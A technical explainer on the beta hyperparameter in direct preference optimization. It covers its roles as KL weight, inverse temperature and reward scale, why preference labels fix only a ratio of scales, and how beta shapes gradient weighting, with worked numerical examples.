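# The beta parameter in direct preference optimization as KL weight, inverse temperature and reward scale

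## The loss, the log-ratio and the implicit reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt, a response that a labeler chose and one the labeler rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in fewer steps. In RLHF, developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores each response, and then use reinforcement learning to move the language model toward responses with high scores. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function on the comparisons. Zephyr-β made the method popular in October 2023. *Direct Alignment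 Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, also lists Llama 3 Instruct and the Tülu 2 and 3 models as trained with DPO.

The developer has to choose one number in the loss, beta (β), which is positive and often set to 0.1. Beta was originally the weight on a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Most textbooks and papers still introduce it that way, but the derivation of the loss also gives it other roles.

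### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, gives a minimal preference pair in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". Real pairs are usually much longer. A person may label the pairs, but in most popular datasets a strong language model rates the responses.

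To learn from such pairs, DPO needs a model of how labelers choose. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Suppose every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a number that stands for its quality. The probability that a labeler picks y_w over y_l is then

P(y_w over y_l) = σ( (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / s ),

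where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The divisor s is the preference-noise scale: how large a reward difference must be before labelers choose the better response reliably. With s = 1, equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Chess players know the same formula from Elo ratings, where s is about 174 points and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

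Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that the formula depends only on the difference between rewards. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt therefore leaves every predicted choice unchanged, a property DPO depends on.

### The KL-regularized objective

Researchers call a language model in this setting a policy, written π, and write π(y|x) for the probability that it answers the prompt x with the response y. The model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. This sum is a large negative number for a long response.

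The reference policy, π_ref, is the frozen model from which training starts. The log-ratio of a response,

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x),

measures how much more likely the trained policy makes that response than the reference does. Its unit is the nat, the unit that goes with natural logarithms; a log-ratio of 2 nats means that the response has become e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence extends this from one response to the whole policy. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. RLHF uses it as a penalty and looks for the policy that maximizes

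E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

the expected reward minus λ times the divergence from the reference. The KL weight λ is a price: how much reward the policy must gain to justify one more nat of divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could drift toward strange responses that happen to score well under an imperfect reward model, a failure that the literature calls reward over-optimization.

To see how λ works, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference gives each a probability of one half. The best policy under the objective is then as follows.

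| λ | Probability of the better response | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.693 |

At λ = 10 the policy barely moves. At λ = 0.1 it has all but dropped the worse response.

### From the objective to the loss

The table comes from a general formula for the best policy, and deriving that formula is the first step toward DPO. Lambert writes out the full algebra in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training. The main steps are below.

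Since the KL divergence is itself an average over responses from π, the whole objective is the average of r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −λ turns the maximization into a minimization, and the best policy is the one that minimizes the average of

log [ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) ) ].

This has nearly the form of a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. What is missing is that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses, so it is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum,

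Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ),

repairs that. Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward, the reference and λ, but not on π, so it makes no difference to the minimization. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, and the best policy is therefore

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

The optimal policy is the reference with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. According to Lai and colleagues, a small λ makes this factor sharp and concentrates the policy on high-reward responses, while a large λ flattens the factor and leaves the policy near the reference.

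The formula is exact but of little direct use, because nobody can compute Z(x), a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ [ log π⋆(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ] + λ log Z(x).

The reward of a response is λ times its log-ratio under the best policy, plus λ log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between the rewards of the two responses in a preference pair. Both responses answer the same prompt, so λ log Z(x) cancels.

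This leaves λΔ, where Δ is the log-ratio gap, the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry probability becomes σ(λΔ/s), which depends on the responses only through log-probabilities that can be computed. DPO replaces π⋆ with the policy being trained and fits it by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible.

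The usual presentation takes one more step without comment. It gives the sigmoid no divisor, which sets s to 1, and then writes β for λ. The loss on a pair is

−log σ(βΔ),

averaged over the dataset. The convention has lasted: *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) starts from the same sigmoid without a divisor and arrives at the same loss. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes τ instead of β for the KL weight, but it too leaves the sigmoid at unit scale. Setting s to 1 is harmless as a choice of units for the reward. It does mean, however, that the β in the loss stands for the ratio λ/s, and preference labels alone cannot separate the two.

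### The implicit reward

The inverted formula also explains the subtitle of the DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". It holds for more than the best policy under some reward that a developer had in mind. Take any policy whose responses all have some probability under the reference, and define a reward as β times its log-ratio. That policy is then exactly the one that maximizes this reward minus β times the KL divergence. The implicit reward of a response is accordingly

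β [ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ],

and the implicit reward margin of a pair is u = βΔ, the number that enters the sigmoid.

An implicit reward is fixed only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy, and that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β times a log-ratio. A reward written in terms of a policy can therefore represent any pattern of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can describe. Such a policy exists in principle, but gradient descent on a finite set of preference pairs may not find it.

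### One pair by hand

Suppose that at some point in training the two models give a pair these log-probabilities.

| | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −40 | −42 | +2 |
| Rejected response | −55 | −52 | −3 |

The log-ratio gap is Δ = 2 − (−3) = 5 nats. At β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and the implicit reward margin is u = 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.622, so the policy, read as a Bradley–Terry model, predicts that labelers would pick the chosen response 62 percent of the time. The loss is −log 0.622, or about 0.474. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference are the same model, every log-ratio is zero, so every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, for any β.

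Most code subtracts in a different order. The policy gives the chosen response a log-probability 15 nats above the rejected one's, and the reference gives it a lead of 10, which again leaves 5. Only the change from the reference enters Δ, so the reference's 10 nats do not count toward it. A pair that the reference ranked correctly therefore starts with the same loss as a pair it got badly wrong.

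We also can't tell from Δ whether the chosen response became more likely. If its log-probability had fallen to −44 and the rejected response's to −59, the log-ratios would be −2 and −7, but Δ, the margin and the loss would be the same as before. This happens in practice. Lambert shows a training run of the 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widens even though the chosen response's log-probability can drift down. According to the Hugging Face documentation, DPO typically widens the gap by making the rejected response less likely.

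During a run, Hugging Face's trainer logs the average implicit reward of the chosen responses, that of the rejected responses, the average margin between them, and the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. The first three contain β as a factor, but the share does not, because multiplying both rewards by the same positive number cannot change which is larger.

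### How the DPO paper describes beta

Rafailov and colleagues introduce β, in the RLHF objective, as a parameter "controlling the deviation" from the reference policy. In their experiments they treat it as a setting for "policy conservativeness", and in a comment in their published code they describe it as a temperature for the strength of the KL penalty. They use 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. These descriptions lead directly to the common reading that a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. Lambert teaches this reading and adds that a small β leaves the policy free to deviate and to over-optimize. *FestDPO* (2026), which applies DPO to few-step generators, still presents β as the control on "the regularization strength".

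The reading is correct for the objective with a fixed reward, as the toy table shows, but it is less reliable as a statement about distance. The KL distance depends on the rewards as well as β, although Lambert's chapter says that β explicitly sets it in DPO. If the two responses in the toy case had rewards 3 and 0 instead of 1 and 0, the best policy at λ = 1 would lie 0.50 nats from the reference rather than 0.11. DPO training also never measures the KL divergence, which is an average over the policy's own responses. The loss uses log-ratios only for the two stored responses in each pair.

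The same β also scales the reward. The log-ratio is computed from the two models' probabilities without β, and multiplying it by β gives the reward. At a larger β, the same shift away from the reference therefore corresponds to a larger difference in reward.

This explains the Hugging Face documentation's statement that β "controls the strength of the preference signal", which at first looks like the reverse of the common reading. For a fixed policy, a larger β makes the predicted preferences more decisive. The pair above, with Δ = 5, has a predicted preference of 62 percent at β = 0.1 and 92 percent at β = 0.5. But when the labelers' behavior is fixed instead, a larger β means the policy has to move less to match it. If labelers pick one response over another 73 percent of the time, the margin that fits them is 1, which takes a gap of 10 nats at β = 0.1 but only 2 nats at β = 0.5.

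Calling β a "temperature" is ambiguous because its role depends on the formula. In the formula for the best policy, β divides the reward, as a temperature does in physics, and raising it keeps the policy closer to the reference. Inside the sigmoid, β multiplies the log-ratio gap, so it acts as an inverse temperature, and raising it sharpens the predicted preference.

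## Why preference data fix only a ratio of two scales

The β in the DPO loss is λ/s, where λ is the KL weight and s is the scale of the preference noise. Derivations usually set s = 1, so the division doesn't appear. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) keeps s in the derivation and attributes it to errors in the labelers' judgment.

Kruzhilov starts with a labeler who perceives the reward of each response with a random error and picks the response that seems better. If the two errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve common in models of choice) with scale s, their difference follows a logistic distribution. This gives the Bradley–Terry model with the reward difference divided by s. Under the best policy, the reward difference is λΔ, so the probability is again σ(λΔ/s), or σ(βΔ).

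λ is an amount of reward per nat and s is an amount of reward, so the unit of reward cancels and β comes in inverse nats. Suppose a developer thinks of quality on a ten-point scale, with s = 1 point and λ = 0.1 points per nat, so that β = 0.1. Switching to a hundred-point scale multiplies every reward by ten, and s and λ along with them. β stays at 0.1, and so do the labels and the best policy. But if the developer forgets to convert λ and leaves it at 0.1, β drops to 0.01 and every log-ratio gap under the best policy becomes ten times as large.

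Suppose the dataset stays the same and the developer doubles β from 0.1 to 0.2. One description is that λ has doubled. The rewards behind the labels are unchanged, the penalty on each nat of divergence is twice as large, and the best policy moves half as far from the reference model. Another description is that λ is unchanged and s has halved. Labelers are then more sensitive than the developer had assumed, so the same votes imply reward differences half as large, and under the original penalty the policy again moves half as far. Both descriptions lead to the same loss, gradients and trained model. Kruzhilov concludes that a sweep over β cannot by itself distinguish a change in label noise from a change in the normalization of the reward and the KL penalty.

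In some applications, the comparisons contain little or no human noise. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, train models on comparisons computed from test results. One program ranks above another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. They score responses with DPO's implicit reward and describe β simply as the scale of the scores. For a fixed policy, doubling β doubles every score and the KL weight at which that policy is optimal.

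### The two temperatures

Raising β sharpens the preference model, where it acts as an inverse temperature, and flattens the best policy, where it acts as a temperature. The table below shows both effects, assuming that the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and that s = 1, so β = λ.

| β | Predicted preference at Δ = 2 nats | Best policy's odds at a reward difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|
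| 0.1 | 55% | 22,026 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.6 to 1 |

The middle column holds the policy fixed and the right-hand column holds the reward fixed, so the two columns do not describe the same training run. Kruzhilov gives the limits of the preference model with λ fixed. As s shrinks toward zero, β grows without bound and the sigmoid becomes a step function, so any positive gap gives a preference probability of 1. As s grows without bound, β goes to zero and the probability approaches 1/2 for every gap.

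In some papers, a larger β means weaker regularization, the reverse of its meaning in DPO. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) puts 1/β in front of the KL penalty and calls β an inverse temperature, so a KL weight of 0.1 is β = 10. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also uses β for the inverse temperature of a policy and 1/β for the weight on the regularizing term.

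### The best fit when the label probabilities are known

During DPO training neither the policy nor the reward is fixed in advance. The labels are, and for them the two temperatures cancel. Suppose that a fraction p of labelers, strictly between 0 and 1, prefers y_w, and that the policy is flexible enough to give this pair any gap. With u = βΔ, the average loss on the pair is

−p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u).

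Its derivative with respect to u is σ(u) − p. The loss therefore reaches its minimum where σ(u) = p, which means

βΔ = log( p/(1 − p) ).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the label, which doesn't contain β, so the fitted margin is the same at every β and Δ shrinks as 1/β. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives the result in terms of odds: the best policy's odds between the two responses are the reference's odds times (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

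Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference, and let 80 percent of labelers prefer the first.

| β | Fitted margin βΔ | Gap Δ (nats) | Policy odds | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.386 | 0.69 | 2 to 1 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1.386 | 1.39 | 4 to 1 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.386 | 2.77 | 16 to 1 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 1.386 | 13.86 | about a million to 1 | 0.69 |

At β = 1, the policy matches the vote and gives the first response 80 percent of the probability. Below 1, it favors the majority's choice more strongly than the vote did. At the common setting of 0.1, a 55 percent majority turns even odds into 7 to 1, and a 60 percent majority turns them into 58 to 1. The KL divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.693 nats, because a policy that starts with two equally likely responses can do no more than drop one of them, but the gap can grow without limit.

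The lowest attainable loss is 0.500 in every row, so with a flexible policy no value of β fits the labels better than any other, and β can't be estimated from them. The labels determine only the ratio of a reward difference to the noise scale. A vote of 80 percent, for example, means that the two rewards are 1.386 noise scales apart, and β converts noise scales into nats. Kruzhilov writes that the DPO likelihood identifies the ratio λ/s. λ and s do enter the loss only through that ratio, but the developer sets its value by choosing β.

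Changing β does not change the fitted margins, even if labelers do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. For instance, votes among three responses may be inconsistent, so that no set of rewards reproduces them all and the best fit is a compromise. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that a flexible policy can represent every class of equivalent rewards with any β. The best fit is therefore chosen from the same rewards for every β and has the same margins.

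Since Δ is the label log-odds divided by β, doubling both leaves the policy unchanged. A 94 percent vote has twice the log-odds of an 80 percent vote, so at β = 2 it produces the same 4-to-1 policy that the 80 percent vote produces at β = 1. A developer who switches datasets may therefore need to change β. Suppose expert labelers have half the noise scale of crowd workers judging the same responses. To apply the same penalty per nat of divergence on both datasets, the developer has to use twice the β on the experts' labels. If β stays at 0.1 for both, training on the experts' labels makes the gaps twice as large, even though the responses are the same.

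The value of β also depends on the noise distribution the developer assumes. Kruzhilov shows that λ and s enter only as a ratio for a wide family of distributions, including Gaussian errors, which replace the sigmoid with the cumulative normal curve. But when 80 percent of votes favor one response, the fitted margin is 0.842 with Gaussian errors, compared with 1.386 under the sigmoid. At β = 0.1, the same labels therefore give policy odds of about 4,500 to 1 with Gaussian errors and about a million to 1 under the sigmoid.

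The best policy's ranking of two responses also depends on the reference model, whose log-probabilities for them can differ by tens of nats, especially if one is longer. Suppose the rejected response's log-probability is 20 nats higher under the reference, and 80 percent of annotators prefer the other response. At β = 0.1, that preference shifts the difference by only 13.9 nats, so the best policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. To reverse the order, β would have to be below about 0.07.

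Chen and colleagues used their formula to compute how often a perfectly trained policy would give the chosen response the higher probability. For Zephyr-7B-DPO on the AlpacaFarm validation data, the share was between 90 and 100 percent, depending on β, but the released model reached only 42 percent. After correcting for response length, the range was 86 to 100 percent and the model reached 54 percent. The formula describes the minimum of the loss, and the trained models they tested were far from it.

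### When an unknown scale matters

Statisticians call a quantity partially identifiable when even unlimited data would narrow it down only to a set of candidates. Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether this ambiguity matters in reward learning. They describe a data source as a function that takes a reward and returns data. Rewards that produce the same data form a group, and more data from that source cannot distinguish them. The ambiguity is harmless for an application, such as computing a policy, if every reward in a group gives the same result.

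Their paper deals with sequential decision problems, but the test also works for preference pairs. If s is known, only the constant for each prompt remains ambiguous, and it does not affect the best policy. If s is unknown, the reward r with noise scale s and the reward 2r with noise scale 2s belong to the same group.

The scale of the rewards affects the best policy at a given λ, although it doesn't affect which of two responses is better, since doubling all rewards preserves their order. With an 80 percent vote for one response and λ = 1, a noise scale of 1 implies a reward difference of 1.386 and policy odds of 4 to 1. A noise scale of 2 implies a difference of 2.773 and odds of 16 to 1.

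According to Skalse and colleagues, researchers often respond to partial identifiability by adding assumptions until only one reward fits the data, whereas they prefer to describe all the rewards that fit. DPO's convention of s = 1 is one of these added assumptions. Preference labels cannot be used to disprove it, so measuring s requires information from outside the labels.

### Log-linear policies

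The flexible policy in these calculations could set every gap separately, but a language model cannot because all its responses come from the same parameters. The simplest policy with shared parameters is log-linear. It describes each response by a list of numerical features φ(x, y) and makes its probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)), where θ contains one weight per feature. The reference policy has weights θ_0.

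The constants that make the probabilities sum to 1 depend only on the prompt, so they cancel in the log-ratio gap:

Δ = (θ − θ_0)·(φ_w − φ_l).

If w stands for β(θ − θ_0), the implicit reward margin is w·(φ_w − φ_l) and the loss on a pair is

−log σ( w·(φ_w − φ_l) ).

This is ordinary logistic regression, without an intercept, on the differences between the two responses' features, and β no longer appears in it. A developer could fit w once and then calculate the policy for any β from θ = θ_0 + w/β.

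For example, suppose one feature is 1 if the response cites a source and 0 otherwise, and the regression gives it a weight of 0.5. At β = 0.5, the policy's weight for that feature is 1 higher than the reference policy's, which multiplies the odds of a response with a source over an otherwise identical one without by 2.7. At β = 0.1, the same regression raises the weight by 5 and multiplies the odds by 148.

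This equivalence holds for the minimum of the loss. It fails if anything limits how far θ can move, such as weight decay toward θ_0 or a finite number of training steps, because the same distance in θ corresponds to a larger w when β is larger.

The equivalence also does not make the regression a good one. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference is uniform, and the policy has a single parameter θ that gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. This policy can make the first response more likely than the third only by lowering the probability of the second, which is the best.

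Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses. Labelers prefer the first, so training raises θ, and the policy ends up favoring the second-best response over the best. At β = 1, the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. This happens even with arbitrarily many labels and no labeling errors beyond Bradley–Terry noise.

This policy is log-linear, with a single feature equal to 1, −1 and 0, so the product βθ comes out near 1 whatever β is. Raising β makes the drop in average reward smaller but cannot turn it into a gain. At β = 10, the average reward still falls to about 1.97. Changing the mix of comparisons can raise the average reward. With equal numbers of all three pairs, the same fit gives βθ of about −0.43, and the best response becomes more likely.

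### What changes with a neural network

Gopalan and colleagues state the general result in terms of the set of rewards that a model can represent. At a given β, each setting of the model's parameters defines one implicit reward in this set. With enough data, DPO picks the reward whose predicted choices are closest to the labelers' true choice probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the true reward is in the set, DPO recovers it and the policy is the one that RLHF aims for. If not, the model is misspecified, and the result depends on which pairs the developers collected.

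Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles every reward in the set. The set stays the same for a fully flexible policy, because it already contains every reward, up to a constant for each prompt. It also stays the same for a log-linear policy, because the set is a plane through the origin and doubling every point of such a plane gives the same plane. A neural network's log-ratios are not linear in its parameters, so its set is curved, and doubling it generally produces a different set. β then affects the fit itself as well as the conversion from margins to gaps.

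A policy with one parameter t can show this. Suppose there are two prompts, each with two responses that are equally likely under the reference, and the policy's log-ratio gap is t on the first prompt and t² on the second. On the first prompt, labelers prefer the first response 73 percent of the time, which is log-odds of 1. On the second, they are indifferent. Both prompts have the same number of comparisons. A flexible policy would fit margins of 1 and 0 at any β. Minimizing the loss over t gives the following for the first prompt.

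| β | Fitted margin βΔ | Gap Δ (nats) | Gap under a flexible policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.57 | 10 |

At β = 10, the policy needs only a small t to match the vote on the first prompt, and t² is negligible. At β = 0.1, matching that vote would require t = 10, which would also make the margin on the second prompt 10, although labelers are indifferent there. The best compromise leaves the first prompt's margin at less than a sixth of the value that matches the vote. As β decreases, this policy fits the labels worse, and the gap grows much more slowly than 1/β.

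Researchers do not yet know how strongly real language models show this effect. Gopalan and colleagues replace the curved set with a flat one that touches it at the reference and does not depend on β. They prove that the approximation error becomes arbitrarily small for large enough β, and they restrict their theory to β well above 1. Developers usually choose a β of around 0.1, where the best policy lies further from the reference and the theorem does not guarantee a small error.

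AuxDPO addresses the misspecification by adding auxiliary variables to the DPO loss, so that the fit can also use rewards the model cannot represent. In the paper that proposes it, AuxDPO agreed with held-out human preferences more often than DPO did.

### Unanimous labels and single labels

All these fits had label probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when labelers always prefer one response. The log-odds of the label are then infinite. The loss −log σ(βΔ) keeps falling as Δ grows and never reaches its lower bound of zero, so the best gap is infinite for every β. The best policy never produces the rejected response, however large the KL weight. The penalty loses most of its effect even before agreement is unanimous. With 99 percent agreement, the fitted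 margin is 4.6, which requires a gap of 46 nats at β = 0.1.

Datasets often show no disagreement between labelers, even though labelers who would always agree are rare. Suppose that the true probability of preferring the better response is 0.8. Three labelers will all choose it about half the time, and a single label can't show disagreement at all. Azar and colleagues point out that a policy fitted to a sample with no disagreement drops the rejected response completely, just as if the preference were certain. With one labeler, the dropped response is the better one in a fifth of cases. Chen and colleagues also distinguish a truly deterministic preference from a single recorded vote, and say that a single vote calls for a better estimate of the probability, for example from more labels. They note that the vast majority of datasets have a single rater or publish only aggregated preferences.

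The argument is strongest for a policy that can treat every pair separately. When pairs share parameters, the fit pools their labels, even if each pair has only one label. In the log-linear case, a hundred pairs with the same feature difference and an 80-to-20 split in their labels give a fitted margin of 1.386, the same as one pair labeled by a hundred people with that split. The fitted weights become infinite only if some choice of weights ranks every pair in the dataset as the labelers did. A language model large enough to memorize its training pairs is closer to the case that Azar and colleagues describe than a regression with ten features. Their experiments use simple bandit problems, in which the policy picks one action from a fixed set, so they do not show how close a language model comes to that case.

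The same labels cause less trouble in two-stage RLHF. The reward difference that best fits a unanimous pair is still infinite, but in practice developers regularize the reward model, which keeps the difference finite. The reinforcement-learning stage then weighs a finite reward against the KL penalty, and λ has its usual effect. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting of the reward model is crucial to keeping the final policy near the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* repeats the warning that DPO policies may be under-regularized and become deterministic.

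As a remedy, Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which maximizes the probability of winning a comparison instead of its log-odds. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. In Kruzhilov's notation, the loss on a pair is (Δ − 1/(2β))², which is smallest at the finite gap Δ = 1/(2β), or 5 nats for β = 0.1.

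A finite gap still does not determine the distance from the reference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), a reply to this proposal, objects that IPO and DPO both control the ratio of two responses' probabilities but not either probability itself. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely responses under the reference, and labelers compare only the first two, with 80 percent preferring the first. At β = 1, probabilities of 0.53, 0.13 and 0.33 fit these preferences perfectly, as do 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.13 nats for the first set and 0.72 for the second.

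When the gap that minimizes the DPO loss is infinite, the trained policy depends on where training stops. If training stops once the predicted preference reaches 99 percent, the gap is 46 nats at β = 0.1 and 9.2 nats at β = 0.5, so β has the effect expected of a KL weight. If training stops once the gap reaches 10 nats, the gap is the same at both values of β. The optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps determine which case is closer to an actual run.

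## How beta changes the size and the weighting of training updates

Each training step uses the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss changes with the model's parameters. β appears in this gradient twice, once as a multiplier on every update and once inside a sigmoid that sets the weight of each preference pair.

### The two factors of the gradient

The loss on a pair is −log σ(βΔ). The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z), and the chain rule adds a factor of β because z = βΔ. Hence

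∂L/∂Δ = −β σ(−βΔ).

The sign is negative because a wider gap lowers the loss, so training raises Δ. The prefactor β scales the update from every pair by the same factor. The sigmoid σ(−βΔ) is the probability that the rejected response is preferred, under the Bradley–Terry model implied by the policy. It starts at one half, falls toward 0 as the policy separates the pair correctly, and rises toward 1 if the policy comes to favor the rejected response.

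One more use of the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the parameters, which *Direct Preference Optimization* writes as

−β σ(−βΔ) [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ].

The bracket is the direction that makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. β and the reference model affect the update only through the weight in front of the bracket. The experiments in *Direct Preference Optimization* suggest that this weight matters. An unweighted baseline that raised the log-probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones produced summaries of forum posts that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

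The table gives the size of the gradient with respect to Δ at two common settings.

| Gap Δ (nats) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.062 | 0.462 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

At the start of training, where every gap Δ is zero, the gradient is five times as large at β = 0.5 as at β = 0.1. The two gradients are about equal at a gap of 5 nats, and at 20 nats the gradient at β = 0.1 is about 500 times as large as at β = 0.5. Raising β strengthens the gradient on a pair as long as the margin βΔ is below about 1.28, a predicted preference of 78 percent. Above that, raising β weakens the gradient because the sigmoid falls faster than the factor β grows.

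β also changes the relative weights of pairs. A pair that the policy has misordered by 5 nats gets 1.6 times the weight of a pair it has ordered correctly by 5 nats at β = 0.1, but 12 times the weight at β = 0.5. If the misordered pair is mislabeled, a larger β makes the mistake count for more. At very small β the weights hardly differ. With β = 0.001, the sigmoid falls only from 0.5 to 0.475 as the gap grows from 0 to 100 nats, so DPO comes close to the unweighted baseline, apart from the size of its steps.

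### Beta as a filter on pairs

*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this uneven effect in a related method, simple preference optimization (SimPO). SimPO drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. The gap between two responses' scores is typically a fraction of a nat, and SimPO's β is larger than DPO's. SimPO also subtracts a target margin inside the sigmoid, which the paper leaves out of its analysis.

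With a gap Δ of 0.5, the gradient size βσ(−βΔ) is about 0.38 at β = 5 and 0.07 at β = 10, so doubling β cuts it by more than four-fifths. With a gap of −0.5, where the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order, doubling β raises the gradient from 4.6 to 9.9. The two values of β give equal gradients at a gap of about 0.18. Fan and colleagues conclude that β does more than scale the rewards, because a larger value also filters out pairs that the policy already separates well. Raising β to strengthen the correction of misordered pairs also weakens the signal from well-separated ones, which they consider a reason why β is hard to tune.

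Fan and colleagues use this to explain an earlier result from β-DPO, a 2024 method that adapts β to the data. As β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the win rate fell from 43 to 33 percent for models trained on pairs of similar quality and rose from 7 to 31 percent for those trained on pairs of clearly different quality. They argue that pairs of similar quality are in the middle of the distribution of gaps, where a small β keeps their weights even. They also argue that data with large quality differences contain more badly misordered pairs, which benefit from a large β.

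The explanation only partly applies to DPO. SimPO compares the policy's own scores, so its pairs have different gaps, and therefore different weights, from the first step. In DPO, every pair starts at Δ = 0 with the same gradient of β/2. The filter has no effect until training spreads the gaps out, and it removes little until they reach the order of 1/β.

### Step size under plain gradient descent

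Plain gradient descent changes the parameters by −η times the gradient, where η is the learning rate. When each step uses a random batch of pairs, the method goes by the name of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For a single pair, Kruzhilov derives the resulting change in the gap, to first order in η, as

η β σ(−βΔ) g²,

where g is the length of the gradient of Δ with respect to the parameters. It enters squared because it affects both how far the parameters move and how strongly the gap responds to that movement.

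At the start of training the sigmoid is one half, so an SGD step changes Δ by ηβg²/2, and doubling β doubles that change. The margin u = βΔ contains another factor of β, so its change scales with ηβ² and quadruples. At a fixed learning rate, a larger β under SGD therefore moves the policy away from the reference faster at first, although a larger β is commonly read as keeping the policy closer to it.

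Halving η when β doubles restores the initial step in Δ, but the two runs still differ. The sigmoid weight approaches zero at a smaller gap in the run with the larger β, and in several of Kruzhilov's comparisons that run ended several times closer to the reference.

In a batch, training on one pair also changes the gaps of other pairs. Each pair's gap still changes by ηβ times a second factor, which is now an average over the batch. Each pair in the batch contributes to that average its weight times the overlap between its gradient and the gradient of the pair whose gap is being measured. A pair's gap can therefore keep changing after its own weight has fallen almost to zero, because similar pairs still contribute.

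Kruzhilov checked the prefactor in SGD runs on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human-labeled comparisons. At the first logged step, the average absolute gradient per parameter was 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.0005 and 1.64 × 10⁻⁵ at β = 0.002, four times as large. The ratio of gradient to β was the same to within about 2 percent at all four settings from 0.0005 to 0.01. This is more a check on the code and logs than a test of theory, because the proportionality is exact at Δ = 0. In a separate run at β = 0.075, the ratio was about 13 percent lower over the early steps, probably because at that β even a gap of a few nats moves the sigmoid noticeably below one half.

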